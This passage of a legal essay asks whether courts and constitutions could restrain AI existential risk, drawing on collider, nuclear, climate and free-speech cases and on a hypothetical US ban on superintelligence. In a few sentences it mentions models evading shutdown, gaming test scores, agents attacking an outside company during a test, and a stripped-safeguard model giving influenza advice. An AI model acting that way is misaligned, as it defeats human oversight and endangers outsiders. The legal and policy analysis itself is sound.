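Courts have already heard cases about the end of the world. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine under the French-Swiss border that smashes particles together. They feared that it might destroy the Earth by creating a small black hole or starting one of two runaway reactions. The collider belongs to CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, but the United States had helped to pay for it. Sancho and Wagner relied on an American law that requires an environmental study before any "major Federal action".

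In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), a judge in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether CERN's collider was safe. She noted that the United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. Earlier courts had found that a 10% share was too small to make a project a major federal action. She added that Congress had not passed the law so that scientists could continue their debate in court, and that policy disagreements belonged in politics.

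Wagner appealed and lost for different reasons. To sue in an American federal court, a person needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner met none of these requirements. A "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury, the American government did not run the collider, and an order against that government would not bind CERN. The decision is not a binding precedent. It came nine months after the first collisions, which would have been too late if Wagner had been right about the danger.

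Remedy would be less of a problem for AI, because several leading developers are American companies that a court could order to stop. The claimants would still have to identify a law that the companies or the government had broken and show an injury.

American courts do accept a small risk as an injury when somebody can measure it. In 2006, a federal appeals court in Washington heard an environmental group's challenge to a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. One expert had put each person's lifetime risk of a resulting skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so the expected number of cases among them was

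500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5.

The court let the group sue, although the group lost on other grounds. If a court accepted the AI Impacts median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, a group with only 1,000 members could expect 100 victims. But a judge could easily call the 10% speculative, because it summarises personal judgements, whereas the cancer estimate came from a model of ozone, sunlight and disease that scientists could check.

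A suit can also fail when the risk has been measured. In June 2026, the US District Court for the Central District of California dismissed a suit over risks from refineries, *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026), because the plaintiffs had not alleged a "credible threat" that the harm would happen. The court allowed them to amend their complaint. Refineries exist and have had accidents, so plaintiffs who fear an AI that nobody has built would probably find this test harder to meet.

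### Kalkar and the risk that remains

German courts have said much more about how a state should treat unlikely disasters. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects the right to life, and judges read this as requiring the state to protect people from dangers that others create.

In the 1970s, a farmer who lived within a mile of a planned nuclear reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, sued to cancel its licence. The reactor was a fast breeder, designed to produce more plutonium than it uses. An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous machine and sent the question to Germany's federal constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht.

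In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed the reactor. The court agreed that a decision with such large effects on citizens' lives belonged to parliament, but found that parliament had made that decision by passing the act. The act could use open terms such as "existing scientific knowledge", because rigid safety rules would soon be out of date. Officials could also license a reactor without ruling out an accident with absolute certainty. The chance of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the potential consequences, the lower it had to be.

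German lawyers call the risk that is left "residual risk". Nuklearia's *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a flyer by a pro-nuclear group, reprints a passage in which the court said that demanding absolute safety would prevent the state from approving almost any technology. The court said that people have to judge such risks by "practical reason" and that all citizens must bear the uncertainty beyond that.

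Under the ruling, parliament might have to reconsider its original decision on the reactor if new developments cast doubt on it, and every branch of the state had to try to recognise dangers in time. Politicians eventually stopped the reactor. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, builders finished it in 1985, but North Rhine-Westphalia's governing party had turned against nuclear power, and the reactor never received its operating permit. The project ended in 1991.

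The court has also given parliament considerable freedom to restrict a technology. In 2010 it rejected a challenge to restrictions on genetically modified crops (Federal Constitutional Court, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act*, 2010). In 2016 it upheld most of a law that sped up the closure of Germany's nuclear power stations after the Fukushima disaster, but found fault with it on two points (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes*, 2016). The law prevented two companies from using large parts of the electricity quotas they had received in 2002, and it offered no compensation for investments that operators had made because parliament extended the reactors' lifetimes in 2010. A German ban on superintelligence could raise a similar problem if it made recent investments worthless without compensation.

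### The German collider decision

A case about the collider reached the same court in 2010. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to press CERN to limit the collider's energy. She thought that in the worst case the planet might have less than five years left.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) did not require the complainant to wait for a full trial, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before any final judgment, and she could not recover her rights if the world had ended. The judges then said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. A scientific project may go ahead only if current science practically excludes an apocalyptic outcome.

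A sliding scale alone would give too much weight to any story about the end of the world. Suppose a state had to act whenever the expected number of deaths reached one. It would have to act on a 1% chance of 100 deaths, but also on a one-in-eight-billion chance of human extinction. Nobody can show that a bizarre disaster is less likely than that.

The court avoided this problem with a separate requirement that does not become easier to meet as the feared harm grows. People who warn of disaster must explain coherently how it could happen and respond to the evidence against it. They may not rely on a chain of events that nobody could check independently, or merely demand that the state prove them wrong. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the woman did not meet this requirement because her account of the disaster was not coherent.

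The evidence against her was unusually good. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years, and physicists would have to run about a million colliders to match the number of similar collisions they have caused. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. But cosmic rays also strike white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough that they should trap any dangerous black hole, and astronomers can see that these stars have survived.

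### Applying the German test to AI

Nobody has observed a world that built superintelligence and survived, so the AI case has no equivalent of the neutron stars. Expert opinion is also different. Most scientists who had studied the collider danger ruled it out, and even the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved it. By contrast, many AI researchers, including some who build the systems, think extinction or permanent disempowerment is a realistic possibility.

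The court said that a state must take suitable precautions against a catastrophic outcome if scientists seriously discuss the possibility or experts cannot completely exclude it. Warnings about AI seem to meet that standard. Parts of the argument can also be checked independently, such as whether models interfere with shutdown or harm outsiders to get a better test score. The claim that a future system could defeat all human resistance is much harder to check, and a judge who doubted it could compare it with the woman's claim about black holes.

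Even if a claimant overcame that doubt, a German court would find that the state had failed in its duty only if the state had taken no measures, or if its measures were completely unsuitable or fell far short of their aim. Germany could point to the EU AI Act, which already requires developers to assess loss of control. The claimant would have to persuade the court that the act was that inadequate, and the judges say repeatedly that they should not replace the government's scientific judgement with their own.

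Read strictly, one sentence in the collider decision would support a ban on superintelligence, because no developer can now show that science practically excludes an apocalyptic outcome. But a panel of three judges wrote that sentence while explaining why they would not hear a case, and it refers to a scientific project in which Germany took part. The panel left open whether the duty to protect life covered dangers from an international organisation that Germany belongs to, and American and Chinese companies are further beyond Germany's control.

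Kalkar's duty to reconsider may be more useful. European lawmakers agreed on the AI Act before AI agents attacked an outside company during a test, and the act largely exempts testing before release. A German claimant could argue that later events have made the law outdated. If the argument succeeded, parliament would have to reconsider the question, but the court would probably let parliament choose the answer.

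### A duty to protect life

American law offers much less. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers had known of the abuse and left him at home. In 1989, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not generally require the state to protect him from his father. If the Constitution does not require a state to protect a child it knows is in danger, it is unlikely to require Congress to protect the public from a possible danger such as AI.

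European judges recognise a state duty to protect people, and climate cases have shown how far they will enforce it. In *Neubauer*, decided in March 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of the country's climate law after a challenge by young people. The court objected that the law allowed so much carbon dioxide before 2030 that people would later have to accept drastic restrictions on their freedom. It did not find that Germany had failed to protect their lives. Parliament responded within months by setting stricter targets.

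That argument appeals to people who worry about AI, because later generations may lose their freedom altogether if today's governments allow companies to build systems that nobody can control. But nobody can calculate a budget for AI development like the one the German judges had for carbon dioxide. They had an estimate of how much the country could still emit, and they could see that the law would use up most of it by 2030.

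In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had not set a proper limit on its emissions. It did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life. The court let the association sue but rejected the claims of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough.

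Switzerland produces a tiny share of the world's emissions, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The women had to show only that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that the harm would have disappeared if Switzerland had done more. A court might likewise reject a government's argument that it need not regulate AI because other countries would build superintelligence anyway.

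Climate change differs in that every tonne of carbon dioxide Switzerland avoids emitting limits the damage slightly, whatever China does. But if one country refrains from building superintelligence and another builds it, the restraint may achieve only a delay, so the claimants would need evidence that the delay was useful.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, gave a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. It said states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, cooperate with one another, and regulate private companies. A state that fails to do so may be breaking international law. The judges relied on decades of reports from the UN's climate panel. The closest equivalent to those reports for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 countries support. Its 2025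 edition recorded wide disagreement among experts about loss of control.

Winning in court does not guarantee that a government will act. Swiss lawmakers voted in June 2024 to declare that their country had already done enough on climate change. In the United States, young people's climate cases have mostly failed before courts considered their merits. ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026) summarises the Ninth Circuit's June 2026 dismissal of a challenge by 22 young people to three of President Trump's orders on energy. They had claimed that the orders violated their rights to life and liberty, but the lower court had found that they lacked standing and that it could not give them an effective remedy.

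### An obligation to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They regard this as a general principle of international law and use it to interpret the human right to life. States have to protect life from private actors as well as from their own officials, so they must regulate AI developers even though nobody knows how large the danger is.

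The duty to protect life is the firmer part of this argument. The United Nations committee that oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights said in 2018 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. The precautionary principle is less settled. Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact content, and no international court has applied it to AI.

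They also set a very low threshold for action when they say experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero". The same was true of the collider's risk, at least in the sense that nobody could rule it out with absolute certainty. The German court's demand for a coherent and checkable account would strengthen their argument. States could then ignore far-fetched fears, and much of the case for taking AI seriously would survive.

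Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the obligation may not demand much. A duty of due diligence requires a state to make a serious effort, and a government could claim to have done so by mandating tests and incident reports. The argument therefore supports a duty not to ignore the danger more strongly than a duty to ban superintelligence. No court could order the United States or China to comply, since neither accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

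In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin try to bring present harms and existential risk under the same set of rules. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting during research and development, instead of writing separate rules for each use. They describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model then gave advice on obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. Once people could download such a model, a law on particular uses would come too late.

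Earlier control, such as requiring developers to secure their models and test them before release, might prevent some fraud and cyberattacks as well as reduce the chance of a takeover. But it would do little for Loomis. COMPAS is a simple statistical tool, and a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as the tool did. No limit on training computation would apply to COMPAS. Defendants like Loomis need rules about what evidence a judge may use, however well governments regulate advanced AI.

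### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics think concern about existential risk competes with concern about present harms. Politicians have limited time and money, they argue, and stories about the end of the world draw both away from people who suffer now from biased policing or dependence on a few technology companies. The companies may welcome this, since a debate about future machines threatens their present business less. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite critics who made this complaint about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024.

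Bareis and his co-authors examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons between machines and people, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They want researchers to focus on how AI is embedded in society now, because any future catastrophe would have to develop from there.

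Bareis and colleagues' criticism of the literature is useful, but they do not show that the literature has reduced anyone's interest in present harms. Their review also covers only part of the debate, because they searched just two academic databases, in September 2024. They acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the subject. The search also left out preprints and company reports, where much of the technical research on AI safety appears.

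Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction claim in three online survey experiments, published in 2025, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a convenient result.

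Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in every condition were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The study was large enough that the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large drop in concern about immediate harms.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about governments, which do have a fixed number of staff and hours. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence cannot spend the same month on sentencing software, whereas a survey participant can express great concern about both. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

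In 2025 California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risks, and within weeks also adopted a law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Concern about catastrophe did not prevent a law on a present harm in this case, but one state in one year is limited evidence of how legislators behave. Stronger evidence would come from comparing how much money and time governments spent addressing discrimination, privacy and fraud before and after extinction became a common topic in 2023.

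## Whether a ban on superintelligence would survive the US Constitution

Suppose that Congress passed an act to prevent superintelligence, with three rules:

- The training ban: nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.
- The licence: anyone who wants to train a model with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP needs permission from a new federal agency, which tests the developer's systems for dangerous abilities.
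- The secrecy rule: nobody may publish a method that makes training much cheaper unless the agency approves.

Aguirre and Miotti proposed the same two thresholds. The act adds the secrecy rule because cheaper training would let developers build more capable models without crossing either threshold. An AI company that had to cancel a training run could easily show an injury, so it would not lose for lack of standing, as the collider's opponents did.

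### Four tests

The company would probably rely first on the First Amendment, which forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Judges review a law more or less strictly depending on how it affects speech.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show | How probable and how near the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct or ordinary business | A legitimate aim and a plausible link to it | A reasonable guess is enough |
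| Intermediate scrutiny | The law limits speech for reasons unrelated to its message | An important aim, and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary | A real danger, which Congress may forecast from substantial evidence |
| Strict scrutiny | The law singles out speech by its topic or message | A compelling aim and a narrowly drawn rule | Firm evidence of serious harm, which may lie in the future |
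| Prior restraint | The government forbids a publication in advance | Publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Nearly certain and immediate |

No test has a numerical threshold, but the choice of test could decide the case. In 1993 the Supreme Court said that under rational basis a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The AI Impacts median estimate of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment would easily meet that test. It would fall far short of the prior-restraint standard, which comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

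### Code, weights and computation

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in *Bernstein* that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The panel also ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

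In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges must also consider what the code does when it runs. This distinction has often helped the government. In 2001, a court in New York upheld an order barring a hackers' magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order concerned the program's function and not any idea it expressed.

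Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. People don't debate the individual numbers, of which there may be a trillion, and the purpose of the weights is to instruct a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. But the *Bernstein* panel left open whether object code is speech, so the comparison supports their conclusion less than they suggest. The government also cannot ban vinyl records because of the songs on them, even though nobody can read the grooves. However, a record stores a performance that somebody chose, while no engineer chose the individual numbers in a model.

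The training ban is easier to defend than a ban on releasing weights, because it applies before the weights exist and limits the amount of computation regardless of what the model would be used to write. A challenger's best precedent may be a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on paper and ink. The Court objected that the tax singled out the press and that it fell on a few large publishers, since an exemption for small users meant that only 14 of the state's 388 newspapers owed anything one year. A compute threshold would also burden a few large companies. But Minnesota only wanted revenue, which it could have raised with a general tax, whereas Congress would limit computation because it thought that more computation made AI more dangerous. A court would therefore probably apply rational basis or intermediate scrutiny, and the ban could survive either.

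### Whether a model's output is speech

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on two doctrines to make the case for protecting what AI systems write. He works for TechFreedom, an American think tank that is sceptical of regulation.

Barthold first argues that people have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The right belonged to the American reader, so it did not matter whether the foreign publisher had any rights. If Barthold is right, a court can protect a chatbot's answers without deciding that a machine is a speaker.

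Barthold also argues that AI companies exercise editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. He thinks an AI company does something similar when it chooses training data and sets a model's guardrails.

Not all judges have accepted these arguments. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same protection applies when an algorithm makes the choice instead of a person. In 2025 a Florida court refused to dismiss a suit over a teenager's suicide despite the argument that a chatbot's words were speech. The parties later settled. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* describes an August 2026 ruling in which a California judge declined to treat personalised feeds as the platforms' own speech, because the feeds reflected each user's interests.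 Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech and that protecting them could block badly needed safety rules.

The imaginary act is less vulnerable to Barthold's arguments than the laws he mainly attacks, such as bans on AI companions for minors, because the act does not dictate what any chatbot may write. He could reply by citing a 1959 case about a Los Angeles bookseller, in which the Supreme Court ruled that holding booksellers responsible for the contents of every book would leave the public with fewer books to read. A ban on training a model would likewise leave the public without anything that model would have written. But people could still ask any model below the limit about any subject, so a court would probably find that they had enough alternatives.

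First Amendment protection may also be weaker for AI agents. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech group FIRE, discusses an encyclopedia that wrongly identified a poisonous mushroom as edible. Two readers needed liver transplants, but an appeals court would not hold the publisher liable. FIRE wants similar protection for chatbots that provide information, but accepts that systems that act in the world may raise different questions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is not engaging in discussion just because its commands are text.

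### How speculative a danger may be

Kogan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment* that regulators can do very little about the risk of extinction, because the outputs of advanced AI often qualify as protected speech and the systems are unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify an exception. He regards this limit on regulators as a benefit, because it stops speculative fears from holding back useful technology.

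Several precedents favour his side if the act limits speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because studies had not shown that the games caused harm. Under a 1969 ruling, *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government may punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A court that held the act to a similar standard would want evidence that a particular kind of model would probably cause a catastrophe soon, so an undated estimate of 10% would not be enough.

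Mark and Scher require much less for the licence. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group to teach peaceful dispute resolution to the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, both officially listed as terrorist organisations. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a future, uncertain harm can justify limits on speech. But both groups had already killed many people, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. *Holder* therefore supports restricting models that could help terrorists make biological weapons more than it supports restrictions meant to prevent loss of control, a risk that Mark and Scher concede some courts may find too abstract.

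A more recent case helps the government further. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would close the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app, and the government feared that China would exploit their data. The Court accepted this forecast as a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, without requiring proof that China had already done so. Barthold thinks the decision was a mistake. If courts treated the training ban the same way, Congress could cite the attack on Hugging Face and the shutdown experiments, and it would not have to show that catastrophe was imminent or more likely than not.

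The disagreement is therefore partly about law and partly about evidence. Kogan's conclusion follows most easily if judges see the act as a limit on speech and the danger as conjecture. Mark and Scher's conclusion follows if judges see the act as a limit on risky conduct, or think the early evidence supports a reasonable forecast.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court weighed the gravity of a harm, discounted by its improbability, against the loss of free speech. People who fear extinction from AI reason in a similar way. Under the Court's formula, a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion lives counts as eight million deaths and could justify almost any restriction. The Court used the formula to uphold prison sentences for leaders of the American Communist Party, and effectively abandoned it in *Brandenburg*. That history is a good reason not to revive the formula, because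 a government can always imagine a disaster large enough to justify the restriction it wants.

Intermediate scrutiny also lets companies raise the futility argument in court. The Supreme Court said in 1994 that a rule limiting speech must reduce the harm it targets "in a direct and material way". A developer could argue that the training ban fails this test because China would build superintelligence anyway. But a delay of several years would probably count as a material benefit if Congress had collected evidence that people could use the time to make AI safer.

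### What the licence could test

Courts usually insist on safeguards when people need official permission to speak. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. The last is a problem for safety cases, in which the developer must show that a system is safe. If judges treated the licence like a film licence, the agency would have to prove danger, but if they treated it like a nuclear reactor licence, the developer would have to prove safety, as reactor operators already do.

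A 2002 Supreme Court case suggests a compromise. The Court upheld Chicago's rule requiring a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people in its parks, which organisers of rallies for legalising marijuana had challenged. Because the rule concerned crowding and damage and applied whatever the speakers wanted to say, the city needed clear standards and court review but not the full set of safeguards. A licence requirement based on the amount of computation is similar.

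The agency's tests would be easier to challenge in court than the threshold. A test of whether an agent evades shutdown or hacks outside computers is about behaviour, but a test of whether a model explains how to make a deadly virus depends on the topic of its answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the rule could still survive that scrutiny if it covered only severe dangers and followed the companies' own safety policies, since the companies would then find it harder to call the rule excessive. A test for political bias would probably fail strict scrutiny.

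The agency could also require developers to disclose information. California requires them to publish a summary of their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI claimed that this unlawfully compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge found that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, and commercial speech receives less protection.

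### Secret research

The secrecy rule is much more likely to be struck down, because it would forbid people to publish research papers, which are speech. The government's best precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to secrets and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that a nuclear war could destroy everything, including free speech.

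The order lasted about six months and protected very little, because another newspaper then printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no government contract. Mark and Scher treat this as a model for AI research but admit that its legal foundation is unsteady. Prosecutors rarely test the law, partly because a trial might reveal more secrets.

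The comparison is weaker for AI in two ways. The government had exploded hydrogen bombs and could describe what they did, but it has no such evidence about superintelligence. Mark and Scher think a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence of danger. Nuclear physicists can also usually tell when a paper is about bomb design, whereas a method that makes training cheaper may have thousands of harmless uses. A general ban on publishing such methods would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

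Congress has safer ways to slow the spread of dangerous methods. It could require secrecy for research the government funds, much as the Central Intelligence Agency requires its officers to submit their writing for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former officer's profits from a book he published without permission. Congress could also let people publish a method but forbid its use in large training runs. That would regulate conduct, but it would not keep the method from foreign laboratories.

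### What the agency could decide

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered a plan to move American electricity generation away from coal. The Environmental Protection Agency based the plan on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power stations. The Court ruled that, under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of such economic and political importance. *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling against deference to agencies, further limits what agencies can do.

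Both decisions matter less for the imaginary act than for attempts to regulate AI under older statutes, because Congress would have written the ban and the thresholds itself. But if the act only told the agency to regulate "advanced AI", a court might not let it later lower the licensing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Congress should therefore say how far the agency may lower each threshold and on what evidence.

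The slow pace of rulemaking would be another problem. According to Mark and Scher, an important new rule can take 210 to 360 days, not counting the time needed to write it: 90 days under White House review, 30 to 180 days open to public comment and another 90 days in final review. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it would fall to about 36% of its original level in 360 days. The usual procedure for approving a new questionnaire to companies adds steps totaling 268 days, though some could overlap with the rest of the process.

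Congress can exempt the agency from much of this. Courts also let agencies skip public comment for good cause, as they did with a 2003 rule for revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk. But the agency would still have to explain its choices. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned a decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the government had not given adequate reasons. An AI agency might lose for the same reason if it could not explain its choice of threshold.

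### Fair procedure

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. This rule gives little protection to the right to do business, and since the 1930s courts have generally upheld economic regulation if it has a rational basis. The company would do better to challenge the procedure by which it lost its licence.

Courts consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and what a better procedure would cost the government. They also ask whether the person already had a right to what they stand to lose. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, advises the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A company that had only applied for a licence would have a weaker claim than one whose licence the agency revoked halfway through a training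 run that had already cost a billion dollars.

This need not prevent an emergency stop. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately and gave the owner a prompt hearing afterwards. The act could treat training runs the same way. A company might also demand compensation for chips it could no longer use as it wished, but American courts rarely order it when owners lose only one use of their property.

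A dispute over military AI in 2026 shows why the procedure matters. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and criticised such uses publicly. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that this violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. In a separate case, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label, citing deference to military decisions during a conflict with Iran. An agency that could refuse licences could similarly punish its critics, so clear standards would protect the public as well as the companies.

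### Congress, the president and the states

Congress could pass the act under its power to regulate commerce between the states. The Supreme Court has read this power broadly enough to cover marijuana that people grow at home for their own use, and AI companies buy chips and sell their services across the country.

A president acting alone has much less freedom. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for parts of his 2023 order on AI, but Mark and Scher argue that this law exists to secure supplies for defence and would not support a ban on releasing models.

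Export controls have proved more powerful. *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* (Thubron) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in America. Anthropic disputed the security concerns, according to *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026), but switched the models off for everyone until it could check users' nationality. Legion, which makes software for lawyers and employs Canadians, sued to overturn the order.

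Such a suit is difficult to win because Congress has exempted most decisions under the export-control law from the usual review of agency actions. The exemption also lets the government act quickly. But the export rules generally do not cover research that is already public.

States can regulate too, unless a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, theirs. They may not discriminate against businesses from other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were outside the state. A state might similarly forbid the sale of models trained above a threshold, but it could not stop a company from training them elsewhere.

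Opponents of state AI laws have tried for some time to override them:

- In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. The Senate removed a weaker version by 99 votes to 1, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*.
- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
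- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome, as Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports.
- In June two members of Congress published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).
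- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws.

None of these efforts had become a federal statute by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the commission can override state law on its own. Courts have had little chance to decide. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it with a milder one before any judge ruled.

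Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes broad preemption less likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the leading bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The imaginary act could do the same. Otherwise, a weak federal law might cancel stronger state laws and leave nobody able to stop a dangerous training run.

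### Lawful and useful

Whether a law is constitutional is a separate question from whether it would work. A ban on training AI models with more than 10³⁰ FLOP would probably survive in court, but it would be useless because a million H100 chips would need about 79 years to reach that limit. A law that let officials silence any AI researcher they distrusted might slow the field considerably, but judges would strike it down.

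The imaginary act's training ban is the rule most likely to survive, but more efficient training methods would weaken it within a few years. The secrecy rule might slow the spread of those methods, but courts are more likely to strike it down than any other part of the act. Congress should state that the rest of the act remains in force if a court strikes down one part, and should give the agency a way to lower the thresholds that does not depend on secrecy.

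| Rule | Likely challenge | Likely outcome | How drafting changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | It restricts a tool for producing speech because of a speculative danger | Probably survives | Congress sets the limit itself, records its evidence and avoids any reference to what models write |
| Licence from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP | It is a prior restraint, the tests single out certain topics, and the agency exceeds its powers or acts unfairly | The licence probably survives, but some tests may not | Tests focus on behaviour and severe dangers; the act sets deadlines, allows appeals and says how far the agency may lower the threshold |
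| Secrecy rule for research | It is a prior restraint on scientific papers | Almost certainly void as a general rule | Secrecy applies only to government-funded work or to specific information with proven, immediate dangers; otherwise the act restricts the use of a method and leaves people free to publish it |
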